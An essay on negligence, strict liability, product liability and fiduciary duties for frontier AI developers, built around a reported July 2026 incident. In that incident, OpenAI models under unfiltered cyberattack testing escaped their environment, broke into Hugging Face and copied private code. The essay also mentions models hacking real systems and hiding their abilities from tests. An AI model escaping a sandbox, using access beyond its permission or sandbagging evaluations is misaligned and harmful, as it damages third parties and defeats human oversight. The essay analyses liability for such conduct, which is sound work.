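# Should the Legal Duties of AI Developers Grow with the Believed Size of AI's Impact?

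## The legal duties at issue and the dispute over AI's risk

Companies that develop artificial intelligence owe legal duties to the people their systems might hurt, and their directors owe duties to the company. Courts and legislatures have long imposed heavier duties on activities that can do more harm. A demolition crew, for example, must take precautions that a house painter need not. This idea is hard to apply to AI because people disree widely about what the technology could do, and specialists' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from near zero to more than half. The question is whether the duties of AI developers, above all frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), should grow with the believed magnitude of AI's impact. Believed magnitude means the size of AI's possible effects, good and bad, as estimated by someone such as a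 developer, an expert, a court or the public. The answer depends a good deal on whose estimate is used.

### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that two models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had deliberately run it without the filters that normally block such behavior. The test environment was supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but the models got out, entered Hugging Face's internal systems, and used four accounts on four other services. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

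The known losses were modest. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that the agents (AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision) downloaded four private code repositories and accessed working credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, though the company was still checking whether customer data had leaked. Hugging Face staff had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

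OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own models were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Forlini's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* puts the peak of the intrusion between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI did not find evidence against its own agents until July 20, a day after an internal alert. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month before that, Sabin reports, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

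Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI said its own security team spotted the activity, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference would matter in court, because it is easier to argue that a company was careful if it caught its own mistake than if it heard about the mistake from the victim.

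Officials responded quickly. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and asking it to stop this kind of test until it could show that the tests were under control. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws. California sued on November 16. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its practices amount to a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. California seeks a court order changing those practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem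 that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the July attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

The incident is a good test case because the harm feared was much greater than the harm done. The attorneys general wrote of an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm" to their citizens, while Hugging Face lost some code, some credentials and a good deal of staff time. The harm could have been much worse if the same agents had entered a hospital's network, and the dispute is over how far OpenAI's duties should reflect that possibility.

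### Four kinds of duty

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A supermarket is liable if a customer slips on oil that staff left in an aisle for an hour, but probably not if the customer slips ten seconds after the bottle breaks, because no reasonable shop could have mopped it up in time. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others), failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. Judges developed these rules case by case, in the United States mostly in state courts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out in a discussion of AI that courts can revise these rules and Congress can override them.

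Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. In the standard example, a contractor who blasts a tunnel with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall even if the crew did everything right, because some risk remains however careful the crew is. Courts reserve strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which older texts call "ultrahazardous". Legislatures can add to the list, as many American states have done for dog bites. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs on it because developers describe their own safeguards as imperfect. The main obstacle, which Porcaro concedes, is that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, and the Hugging Face breach was a theft of data.

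Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective products. Someone scalded when the handle comes off a new kettle can sue the manufacturer without knowing who on the assembly line made the mistake. The defect may lie in how that kettle was built, in the design of every kettle like it, or in missing warnings. American state courts developed most of this law from the 1960s on, and state legislatures have since amended it; in the EU and Britain it comes from legislation. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, finds it promising for AI because it concentrates on defects in the product itself. Another essay in the same Lawfare series treats that focus as a weakness because it draws attention to unsafe features and away from the people who designed and tested them. Product liability also fits the July incident badly because the prototype that led the intrusion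 was never for sale.

A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty and care owed by someone entrusted with another's interests. For example, an aunt who manages a child's inheritance may not sell herself the family house at half price or neglect the money. Company directors owe similar duties to their company. In the United States, these duties come from state company statutes and court decisions, especially those of Delaware, where many large companies incorporate. In England, they are in the Companies Act 2006. Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI's directors for breaking such a duty, because directors owe it to their company, not to outsiders the company harms.

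### What already applies to AI developers

The duty of care in negligence grows with the believed size of AI's impact, and nobody seriously disputes this. Ramakrishnan, in a study of tort liability (civil liability for wrongs outside contract) for the makers of general-purpose models, argues that the common law of torts will largely govern frontier development until fuller regulation arrives. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most flexible tool in tort law. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to refuse to impose strict liability on AI makers as long as the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

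Proving that a developer was negligent is hard because the industry's norms are still forming and a jury has little to compare the developer with. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, offers a partial answer by arguing that voluntary safety standards already carry weight in American negligence cases, since courts ask what practice is reasonable and not merely what is common. A model's opacity does not always prevent a court from finding fault. Anat Lior, another law professor whom Axios interviewed, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software. A California law in force since January 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), also bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused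 the harm".

American courts usually deny negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Negligence law therefore applies clearly to a model that helps injure someone, but much less clearly to one that copies private code. This may help explain why the suits over the July incident at Hugging Face rely on other law. California sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, and the nonprofit that sued in September did so under the state's computer crime statute.

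The law is unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, but also includes close analogues such as electricity. A chatbot is not tangible, and much of its output is words.

Most of the argument has focused on two cases about teenagers' suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. The ruling is therefore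 one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case. It concerns the app more than the underlying model, and it does not bind other courts.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in a California state court. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, pleaded both theories, claiming that ChatGPT was a defective product, in its design and its warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. Pleading both makes sense because the negligence claim can survive even if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the boy's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Other suits have followed, and Axios counted a dozen over harms attributed to ChatGPT.

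The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity, so it is unclear whether it covers software supplied on its own.

### Whose magnitude?

"Duties should grow with the risk" can mean that duties should grow with the actual risk, a reasonable observer's estimate of it, or the developer's own belief about it.

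Suppose a developer plans to test a model's hacking skills, and an independent check of the test environment would delay the test by two weeks. Everyone agrees that the check is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 1 in 200. Because of a flaw that nobody has found, the true chance is 1 in 50. A competent outside engineer, using what is known in the field, would put it at 1 in 1,000. The developer's chief executive, who has warned about runaway AI for years, privately believes it is 1 in 10. If duties depend on actual risk, the developer must do the check. If they depend on the engineer's estimate, the developer may skip it. If they depend on the chief executive's belief, the developer must do the check, and skipping it looks reckless. If an optimist who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 replaces this chief executive, the duty based on belief disappears, although the test is just as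 dangerous.

Nobody can apply the actual-risk standard in advance, because it depends on facts nobody has. Even afterward, a single escape cannot show whether the odds were 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000.

People often confuse these readings. A critic quotes an executive's warning that AI could be catastrophic, treats the quotation as proof that the danger is real, and concludes that the company fell below the standard of a reasonable developer. This mistake is clearest when the defendant's own rhetoric is the only evidence of how big the risk was. California's complaint offers stronger evidence. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". To support this, according to Stanciuc's account of the complaint, the state cites OpenAI's disclosure to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than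 80 times in testing. If that figure is accurate, it is evidence of what any reasonable person with OpenAI's files would have expected, whatever its executives believed.

### What could grow, and the other half of "impact"

If the risk is larger, the law could require more care, such as making a developer pay outsiders to attack its test environment before each run. It could also remove the need to prove fault, or increase the damages, for instance through punitive damages, which courts award above compensation to punish and deter outrageous or reckless conduct. A legislature could require developers to carry more insurance to cover large claims, much as states already require drivers to be insured. Directors might have to monitor the danger themselves through regular reports to the board, whereas they could leave a smaller risk to management. Someone could reasonably support some of these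 changes without the others, for example by wanting frontier developers to carry far more insurance while still requiring plaintiffs to prove negligence.

"Impact" also includes benefits, and many of those who expect the worst harms from AI also expect the largest gains. Some of those gains would go to people who do not pay for them. Calo's prediction about strict liability rests on courts seeing AI as useful, and The Volokh Conspiracy warns that the threat of liability can deter reasonable designs as well as unreasonable ones. The belief that AI will be enormously important is therefore not by itself an argument for heavier duties.

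The July test had benefits of this kind. OpenAI defends its work on cyber capabilities as a way for security teams to find weaknesses before attackers do. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop such tests, which would remove a source of danger but also one of the better sources of information about how dangerous the models are.

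## Calculating how much care a risk requires

American lawyers usually express the link between risk and care with a formula from a judge's 1947 opinion in a case about a sunken barge. The formula can also show how much the disagreement over AI matters. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold can still agree on many of the precautions.

### The barge and the inequality

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was tied to a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside her. A tug came to pull a barge out of the next row. Two men from the tug adjusted the ropes that held the *Anna C* to the pier and cast off a line between the two rows. The pier ropes then gave way, and wind and tide carried all six barges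 downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her bargee, the man responsible for looking after her, had left twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

The men from the tug had been careless. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, which would reduce what it could recover. Judge Learned Hand went through about a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule. He concluded that the owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how bad the resulting injury would be, and how burdensome adequate precautions were. "Possibly", he wrote, algebra would make the idea clearer. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

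B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the loss if the harm happens. This is the Hand formula.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that barges were constantly moving in and out of the piers, that January days were short and that the war had made everyone hurry, which all raised P. But he also said that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and that the man had to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and left open whether custom might excuse an absence at night. The best-known test in American negligence law therefore began as an illustration in a case without a jury, where it counted against the owner of the sunken barge.

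### One precaution at a time

The formula is easy to misread, because P × L looks like the whole danger. Suppose a factory's machinery causes injuries worth $1 million a year on average, and a guard rail costing $900,000 a year would prevent a tenth of them. The rail costs less than the whole danger, but it prevents only $100,000 of harm. The correct test is marginal, meaning that it compares the extra cost of each added precaution with the extra harm that the precaution prevents:

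extra B < (fall in P) × L

If a precaution makes an accident milder rather than rarer, its expected benefit is P multiplied by the reduction in L. If an activity could go wrong in several ways, the precaution's total expected benefit is the sum of its expected benefits for each.

The outcome of *Carroll Towing* fits this reading. The Second Circuit found that the men from the tug would have ignored any protest the bargee made about the ropes, so his presence would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. He could only have called for the pumps. The owner therefore recovered in full for the damage from the propeller but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Strictly, this was a ruling about causation, but a bargee is worth having aboard only for the harm he would prevent.

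### Three English cases

English judges arrived at much the same factors without the algebra. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that graver harm calls for more care even when an accident is no more likely. Edward Paris, who worked in a London council's garage, had been practically blind in one eye since a wartime injury. In 1947 he was hammering a bolt when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him completely. The council had not given him goggles, and a witness with 37 years' experience of repair shops had never seen a mechanic wear them for such work.

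The Court of Appeal rejected Paris's claim because his bad eye did not make an accident more likely, but the House of Lords reversed. In Hand's terms, P and B were the same for Paris as for his workmates, but L was total blindness instead of the loss of one eye. Even Lord Simonds, who dissented and gave weight to the evidence that mechanics did not wear goggles, accepted that the severity of the injury matters.

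A small risk can be acceptable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground in Manchester and it struck Miss Stone outside her house, nearly 100 yards away. The ball had cleared a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. Witnesses recalled about six balls being hit into the road in 38 years. The club knew that this could happen again, but the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Porter reasoned that if any conceivable accident were enough for liability, nobody could safely drive a car.

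The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, limited that permission in 1966 in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, which lawyers call *Wagon Mound No. 2* after the ship. According to a summary of *The Wagon Mound No.2*, the ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone had failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding set fire to cotton debris in the oil, and the fire destroyed boats and a wharf. The trial judge, whose findings are reproduced in H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, an open casebook page, found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only "in very exceptional circumstances", and therefore ruled for the defendants. The Privy Council held them liable because a reasonable person may disregard a small risk only with a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. There was no reason to go on spilling oil, since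 the spill was an offense and was costing the shipowner money.

*Wagon Mound No. 2* is the most useful of the three cases for AI. Under its reasoning, a developer who sincerely and reasonably believes that a disaster is very unlikely can still be negligent for failing to take an easy precaution against it.

English and American law treat expensive precautions differently. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton* that if a ground cannot be used without substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all". On this view, cost can excuse a failure to take precautions only when the risk is small, whereas under the Hand formula cost always counts. English law has since moved toward balancing the cost of precautions against the risk. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a court may consider whether requiring a precaution would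 prevent a desirable activity.

Ramakrishnan quotes the line to show that negligence law can apply to the decision to do something at all. He pairs it with *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Likewise, not releasing a model can count as a precaution for an AI developer.

### A $200 billion example

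Ramakrishnan also illustrates the marginal test with invented figures. A developer faces a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three safety regimes. A basic regime costing $10 million would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million would cut it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. He uses the figures to argue that negligence law encourages care even in a developer whose assets fall far short of the damage. The figures also show how far estimates of the risk can differ without changing the level of care the formula requires.

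| Step | Extra cost | Fall in risk | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | 2% to 1% | $2 billion | $200 |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 1% to 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.5% to 0.1% | $800 million | about $5 |

Every step passes, so a developer who accepts these figures and stops at the advanced regime is negligent.

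Suppose a skeptic thinks that all the percentages are ten times too high. The basic regime then prevents $200 million of expected harm for $10 million, and moving up to the advanced regime prevents $100 million more for another $40 million, so both are still required. Moving up to the comprehensive regime prevents only $80 million more for another $150 million, so the developer may skip it. A skeptic who thinks the percentages are a hundred times too high would require only the basic regime, and one who thinks they are a thousand times too high would require none of the three.

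The last column of the table shows how much smaller the estimated risk would have to be before each regime was no longer required. For the basic regime, it would have to be about 200 times smaller. For the step to the advanced regime the figure is 25 times, and for the step to the comprehensive regime it is about 5 times. The basic regime is therefore worth having if the chance of catastrophe without any precautions is above 1 in 10,000, and the comprehensive regime only if that chance is above roughly 1 in 270. Lowering the estimated size of the catastrophe has the same effect as lowering its probability, since the formula multiplies the two.

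Disagreement about AI's risk therefore matters much more for costly precautions than for cheap ones. Specialists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of five, so a court asked to require the comprehensive regime has to decide whom to believe. It can often require the basic regime without deciding that, because only someone who thinks the danger is close to zero would object.

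These breaking points assume that the skeptic gives a lower estimate of the risk but agrees about how much the precautions reduce it. A greater risk justifies spending more on a precaution only if the precaution reduces that risk, and some people, including some who are very worried about AI, doubt that the precautions do. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and also believe that current tests would miss a model that was hiding its abilities. For that person, P is high but the tests would barely lower it, so the formula does not justify buying them.

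A judge or board member can avoid a common mistake by asking what each part of a package of precautions costs and how much more harm it prevents, rather than weighing the total cost against a single catastrophe. On the first skeptic's figures, the comprehensive regime prevents $380 million of expected harm for $200 million, and a plaintiff's lawyer could present it as a bargain. But the advanced regime already prevents $300 million of that harm for $50 million, so the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million to prevent only $80 million more. A defendant can make the opposite mistake. On the figures of the skeptic who divides by a hundred, the comprehensive regime prevents only $38 million of expected harm for $200 million, and the developer might conclude that it had no duty to take any precautions. But the basic regime would still have prevented $20 million of expected harm for $10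 million.

### Cheap precautions in the July incident

OpenAI's staff could have paused the test after the monitoring alert of June 27. Suppose that a pause to investigate would have cost $20,000 and that a break-in at another company does $10 million of damage. The pause would have been worth it if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 500. That reduction should be measured from the chance of a break-in after the alert, which was presumably higher than before. These figures are illustrative, but the argument for pausing does not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

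The calculation uses the loss that a reasonable developer would have foreseen, which may be much larger than the loss that occurred. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that is close to the July incident but worse. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. If damage on that scale was foreseeable, a developer whose escaped worm happened to damage only three machines was just as careless, though it would owe less because damages depend on the harm done.

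The halt to testing that the attorneys general requested would be a greater burden, because B would include the knowledge lost. B is then in dispute along with P and L, and people with different views of AI will reach different answers.

Hindsight can make B look too low. After an accident, the plaintiff can choose the one precaution that would have prevented it, and that precaution will often look cheap. Before the accident, the developer may have faced 500 checks that seemed equally useful, each costing $100,000. The fair figure for B may then be closer to $50 million, the cost of all 500, than to $100,000. This defense for developers is weak when they had a specific warning, because the warning showed them where to look.

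### Delay and lost benefits

B includes both the developer's spending on engineers and auditors and the benefits other people lose when a precaution delays a useful model. Those people include the model's would-be users and, if it would have helped find a drug, patients with no connection to the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can take account of such external benefits, and that judges can do so early in a case by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. He cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a case about a claim that an employer had let Covid spread to a worker's household, in which the California Supreme Court treated harmful consequences for the community as a reason to deny a duty.

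Delay can reverse the result in the $200 billion example. Suppose that moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime also delays release by a month, and that the model would bring other people benefits of $1 billion a month. The step now costs $1.15 billion and prevents $800 million of harm, so the developer may skip it. Someone who believes that AI is ten times more important, for good and ill, would put the catastrophe at $2 trillion and the benefits at $10 billion a month. The step would then cost $10.15 billion and prevent $8 billion of harm, so the developer could still skip it even though the feared catastrophe is ten times larger.

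The larger AI's impact is believed to be, the stronger the case for precautions that cost money but take little time, such as better isolation of a test environment. For precautions that take time, the result depends mostly on how the benefits of a month's use compare with the harm that a month's work on the precaution would prevent.

Developers can overstate how much is lost by delaying a release. A month's delay usually just postpones many of the benefits, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. Only the benefits of the delayed model itself should count, so if a rival already sells something nearly as good, users lose little by waiting. Competition can also weaken the case for delay, because waiting prevents less harm if the rival is about to release a model with the same dangerous ability.

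### Putting a value on deaths

Using the formula for a deadly risk requires putting a dollar value on deaths. American regulators do this with the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation has set at around $13 million in recent years. The figure is based on what people will give up to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, Ramakrishnan's $200 billion catastrophe is equivalent to about 15,000 deaths.

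In many American states, court awards for a death mainly reflect what the survivors have lost, such as the dead person's earnings and company. The award for a retired person without dependents can be far below the regulators' figure of $13 million. If a court valued the 15,000 deaths at $2 million each, L would fall to $30 billion, and the developer would have to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. The regulators' figure is better for deciding how much care to take, because precautions protect people while they are still alive, and what those people would pay for safety is more relevant than what their heirs could recover.

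Both methods treat 15,000 deaths in one event as equal to 15,000 separate deaths, so they leave out other harms that a disaster on that scale could cause, such as destroying a town or bringing down a government. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a regulator that used each group's own figure would give poor people less protection. American agencies generally avoid this by using one average for everyone.

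### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The formula gives strange results when the possible loss has no clear limit. Multiplying eight billion lives by $13 million puts the cost of human extinction at about $100 quadrillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth about $100 million, so the developer in the example would have to pay $40 million for the advanced regime even if it did nothing else. Counting future generations would make even smaller probabilities decisive. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance for an event that has never happened, so the answer would depend on a number that was mostly guesswork.

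Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) gives a well-known version of the problem. A mugger without a weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but if he multiplies probability by value, he hands over the wallet. A developer could reverse the argument by claiming that delaying its model carries a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the cure for a plague that would kill everyone. B would then also be about $100 million, and the comparison would be useless.

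The difficulty can arise without any mention of extinction. Suppose that a loss ten times larger is always ten times less likely. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then add as much to the expected loss as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and so does each larger range. The total is infinite unless the size of the loss has a limit. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem about climate change in 2009. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that such results require special assumptions, including that people place unlimited value on avoiding the worst outcome.

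One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and courts already do something like this. In *Wagon Mound No. 2*, Lord Reid separated real risks from those that a reasonable person would dismiss as far-fetched. But a fixed threshold would be easy to evade. A thousand test runs that each carry a one-in-a-million risk add up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000, yet no single run would cross a threshold of 1 in 100,000. A court would have to apply the threshold to the whole testing program.

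Another response is to cap L. At a cap of $200 billion, the basic regime is still required if it lowers the risk by more than 0.005 of a percentage point, so the cap would rarely excuse a developer from cheap precautions. But under the cap, the loss of a city and the loss of everyone count as equally bad. A third response is to require evidence for P, such as earlier escapes from test environments or a demonstrated ability to break into hospital networks. This suits courts best, because they have procedures for testing evidence but none for testing an unsupported one-in-a-billion estimate.

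In 2008 two men sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which they feared could destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 the appeals court held that speculative fear did not give them the right to sue. The ruling suggests how an American court would treat a claim of catastrophe supported only by the fact that nobody can rule it out, although it was about who may bring a case, not how much care physicists owe.

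Pascal's mugging is a fair objection to arguments about AI catastrophe only if the probability is tiny, but critics sometimes use it to dismiss all of them. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% is making an ordinary argument about a serious risk, and a critic has to show that the 2% is wrong. Airlines and nuclear plants take expensive precautions against dangers far less likely than that.

### What jurors hear

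Most American jurors in negligence cases never hear about B, P and L. Under California's standard instruction, number 401, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The instruction does not mention costs or probabilities. But in defective design cases, when a plaintiff relies on the test that compares a product's risks with its benefits, California jurors receive a list of factors that includes the likelihood and gravity of harm and the cost of a safer design. In England a judge almost always decides negligence cases without a jury and gives written reasons, so the balancing is easier to see.

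Benjamin Zipursky, a tort scholar at Fordham University, argued in *Sleight of Hand* (2007) that the Hand formula misdescribes American negligence law. On his account, jurors decide whether the defendant showed the care and competence that people in a community ordinarily expect of one another, not whether it spent the efficient amount on safety. Other critics object on moral grounds. A company that saves $11 million by exposing strangers to $10 million of expected injury passes Hand's test, but the strangers might fairly object to being endangered so that the company can save money.

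Defenders of the formula reply that careful people also weigh risks, though without arithmetic, as when they handle a loaded gun more carefully than a broom. Richard Posner, who did most to turn Hand's remark into a general theory, read about 1,500 American appellate decisions from 1875 to 1905 and argued in 1972 that they broadly followed its logic. The American Law Institute's more recent restatement of tort law lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in deciding whether someone was careless. As a judge in 1987, Posner conceded that the formula is more useful for analysis than for deciding cases, because the parties seldom give the jury figures to put into it.

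Zipursky is right about what jurors hear, and Posner's survey cannot show what jurors were thinking, since it covered appellate opinions. But the appeal to ordinary care gives little guidance about frontier AI. Most people have some idea of how a careful driver behaves, while hardly anyone has a settled idea of how a careful person tests a model that can break into other companies' computers. A juror who tries to form one will probably ask what could have gone wrong and how hard it would have been to prevent.

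The two approaches mostly agree about cheap precautions. A developer that ignored an alarm to save $20,000 looks careless to both an economist and a neighbor. They are more likely to disagree about the comprehensive regime. There, a developer might present a sound calculation and still lose, and jurors can react badly to a company that has put a price on lives. That uncertainty affects how much care the law leads developers to take. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer's incentive to buy the more expensive regimes depends on how closely it expects a court's view of reasonable care to follow the reductions in risk.

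## Deciding whose estimate of the risk counts

The Hand formula requires an estimate of the risk, and a developer, its critics and an outside engineer may give very different figures. English and American courts start from what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have concluded at the time, then take into account anything more the developer actually knew.

### The haystack

In 1835 a Shropshire farmer named Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages owned by a man named Vaughan. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself. According to the report of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), people warned Menlove about the stack repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack caught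 fire and the cottages burned down.

Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment. The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal said that liability under that test would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and that juries could apply the standard of a man of ordinary prudence.

American courts use the same objective standard, so a developer's sincere belief that its model is harmless is no defense if a reasonable developer would have seen the danger. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) describe the standard as uniform across the population, rarely varying with a person's skills or dangerousness, and they would prefer to tailor it to each person. But courts already take into account what a particular defendant knows, which matters a good deal for companies that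 know more about their models than anyone else does.

### Superior knowledge

*Dakter v. Cavallino*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2015, arose from a collision between a car turning left and a 65-foot truck. The truck driver had 31 years' experience. An expert told the jury that a truck takes longer to stop when its trailer is empty, and that drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet roads, which the truck driver had not done. The truck driver objected to the judge's instruction that jurors consider what professional truck drivers know.

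The court upheld the instruction. It quoted section 12 of the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, under which skills or knowledge "that exceed those possessed by most others" are circumstances for the jury to take into account. The standard is still reasonable care, but a reasonable person who knows that empty trailers take longer to stop will drive more slowly.

Telling jurors that experts owe a higher standard of care is a mistake, and a lower court in the truck case worried that jurors might interpret the instruction that way. A lawyer in an AI case would make the same mistake by asking the jury to demand more of a leading developer simply because it is leading, without naming anything it knew that others did not.

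Manufacturers face a stricter rule because courts assume they know what an expert would know. The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of diseases it caused. The court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products, and that its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". The jury had found the manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn, but the court explained that a duty to warn of foreseeable dangers is effectively a duty to take reasonable care.

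The evidence in *Borel* shows how an expert would read research. A 1945 study of Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers and called the work "relatively safe". But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. A later study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of it in almost half. Safety tests for AI can mislead in the same way, because good behavior in hundreds of ten-minute tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it works unsupervised for three days.

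In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers accused of failing to warn to defend themselves by showing that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the product. The EU's development-risk defense is similar.

### When the alarm is mistaken

Under these rules, a developer that is less worried than a reasonable expert must still take as much care as the expert would, and one that has discovered an extra danger must take more. A developer may reasonably take less care than an outsider would recommend if it has evidence of safety, such as 10,000 realistic tests without an escape, but confidence without such evidence does not reduce its duty.

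Section 12 refers to knowledge, and a belief can be wrong. In the earlier example, a check on a test environment was worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above 1 in 200. The outside engineer put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and the chief executive put it at 1 in 10. If the chief executive's figure comes from a general unease about AI, a reasonable person with the same information would still say 1 in 1,000, and the developer may skip the check. If it comes from internal logs showing that agents escaped in 3 of the last 40 tests, any competent engineer who read the logs would want the check. In both cases, the court can ignore the chief executive's number and look at the information behind it.

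Negligence law is about unreasonable risk, and a developer creates none by skipping a check that was not worth making, even if it believed the danger was greater. Counting that mistaken belief would also give companies a reason to appoint people who think the risk is small. There is still a case for counting it, because someone who believes he is endangering strangers and carries on regardless shows contempt for them, even if he is wrong about the danger.

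An executive's alarm can still be a useful clue, since people who run AI companies see test results that outsiders do not. A judge could reasonably cite it when ordering the company to hand over those results before trial. The restatement's older version also mentions superior "judgment", so a plaintiff might argue that the worried executive was a better judge of the risk. The plaintiff would need evidence such as a record of accurate forecasts, because a gloomier estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

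### Custom and voluntary standards

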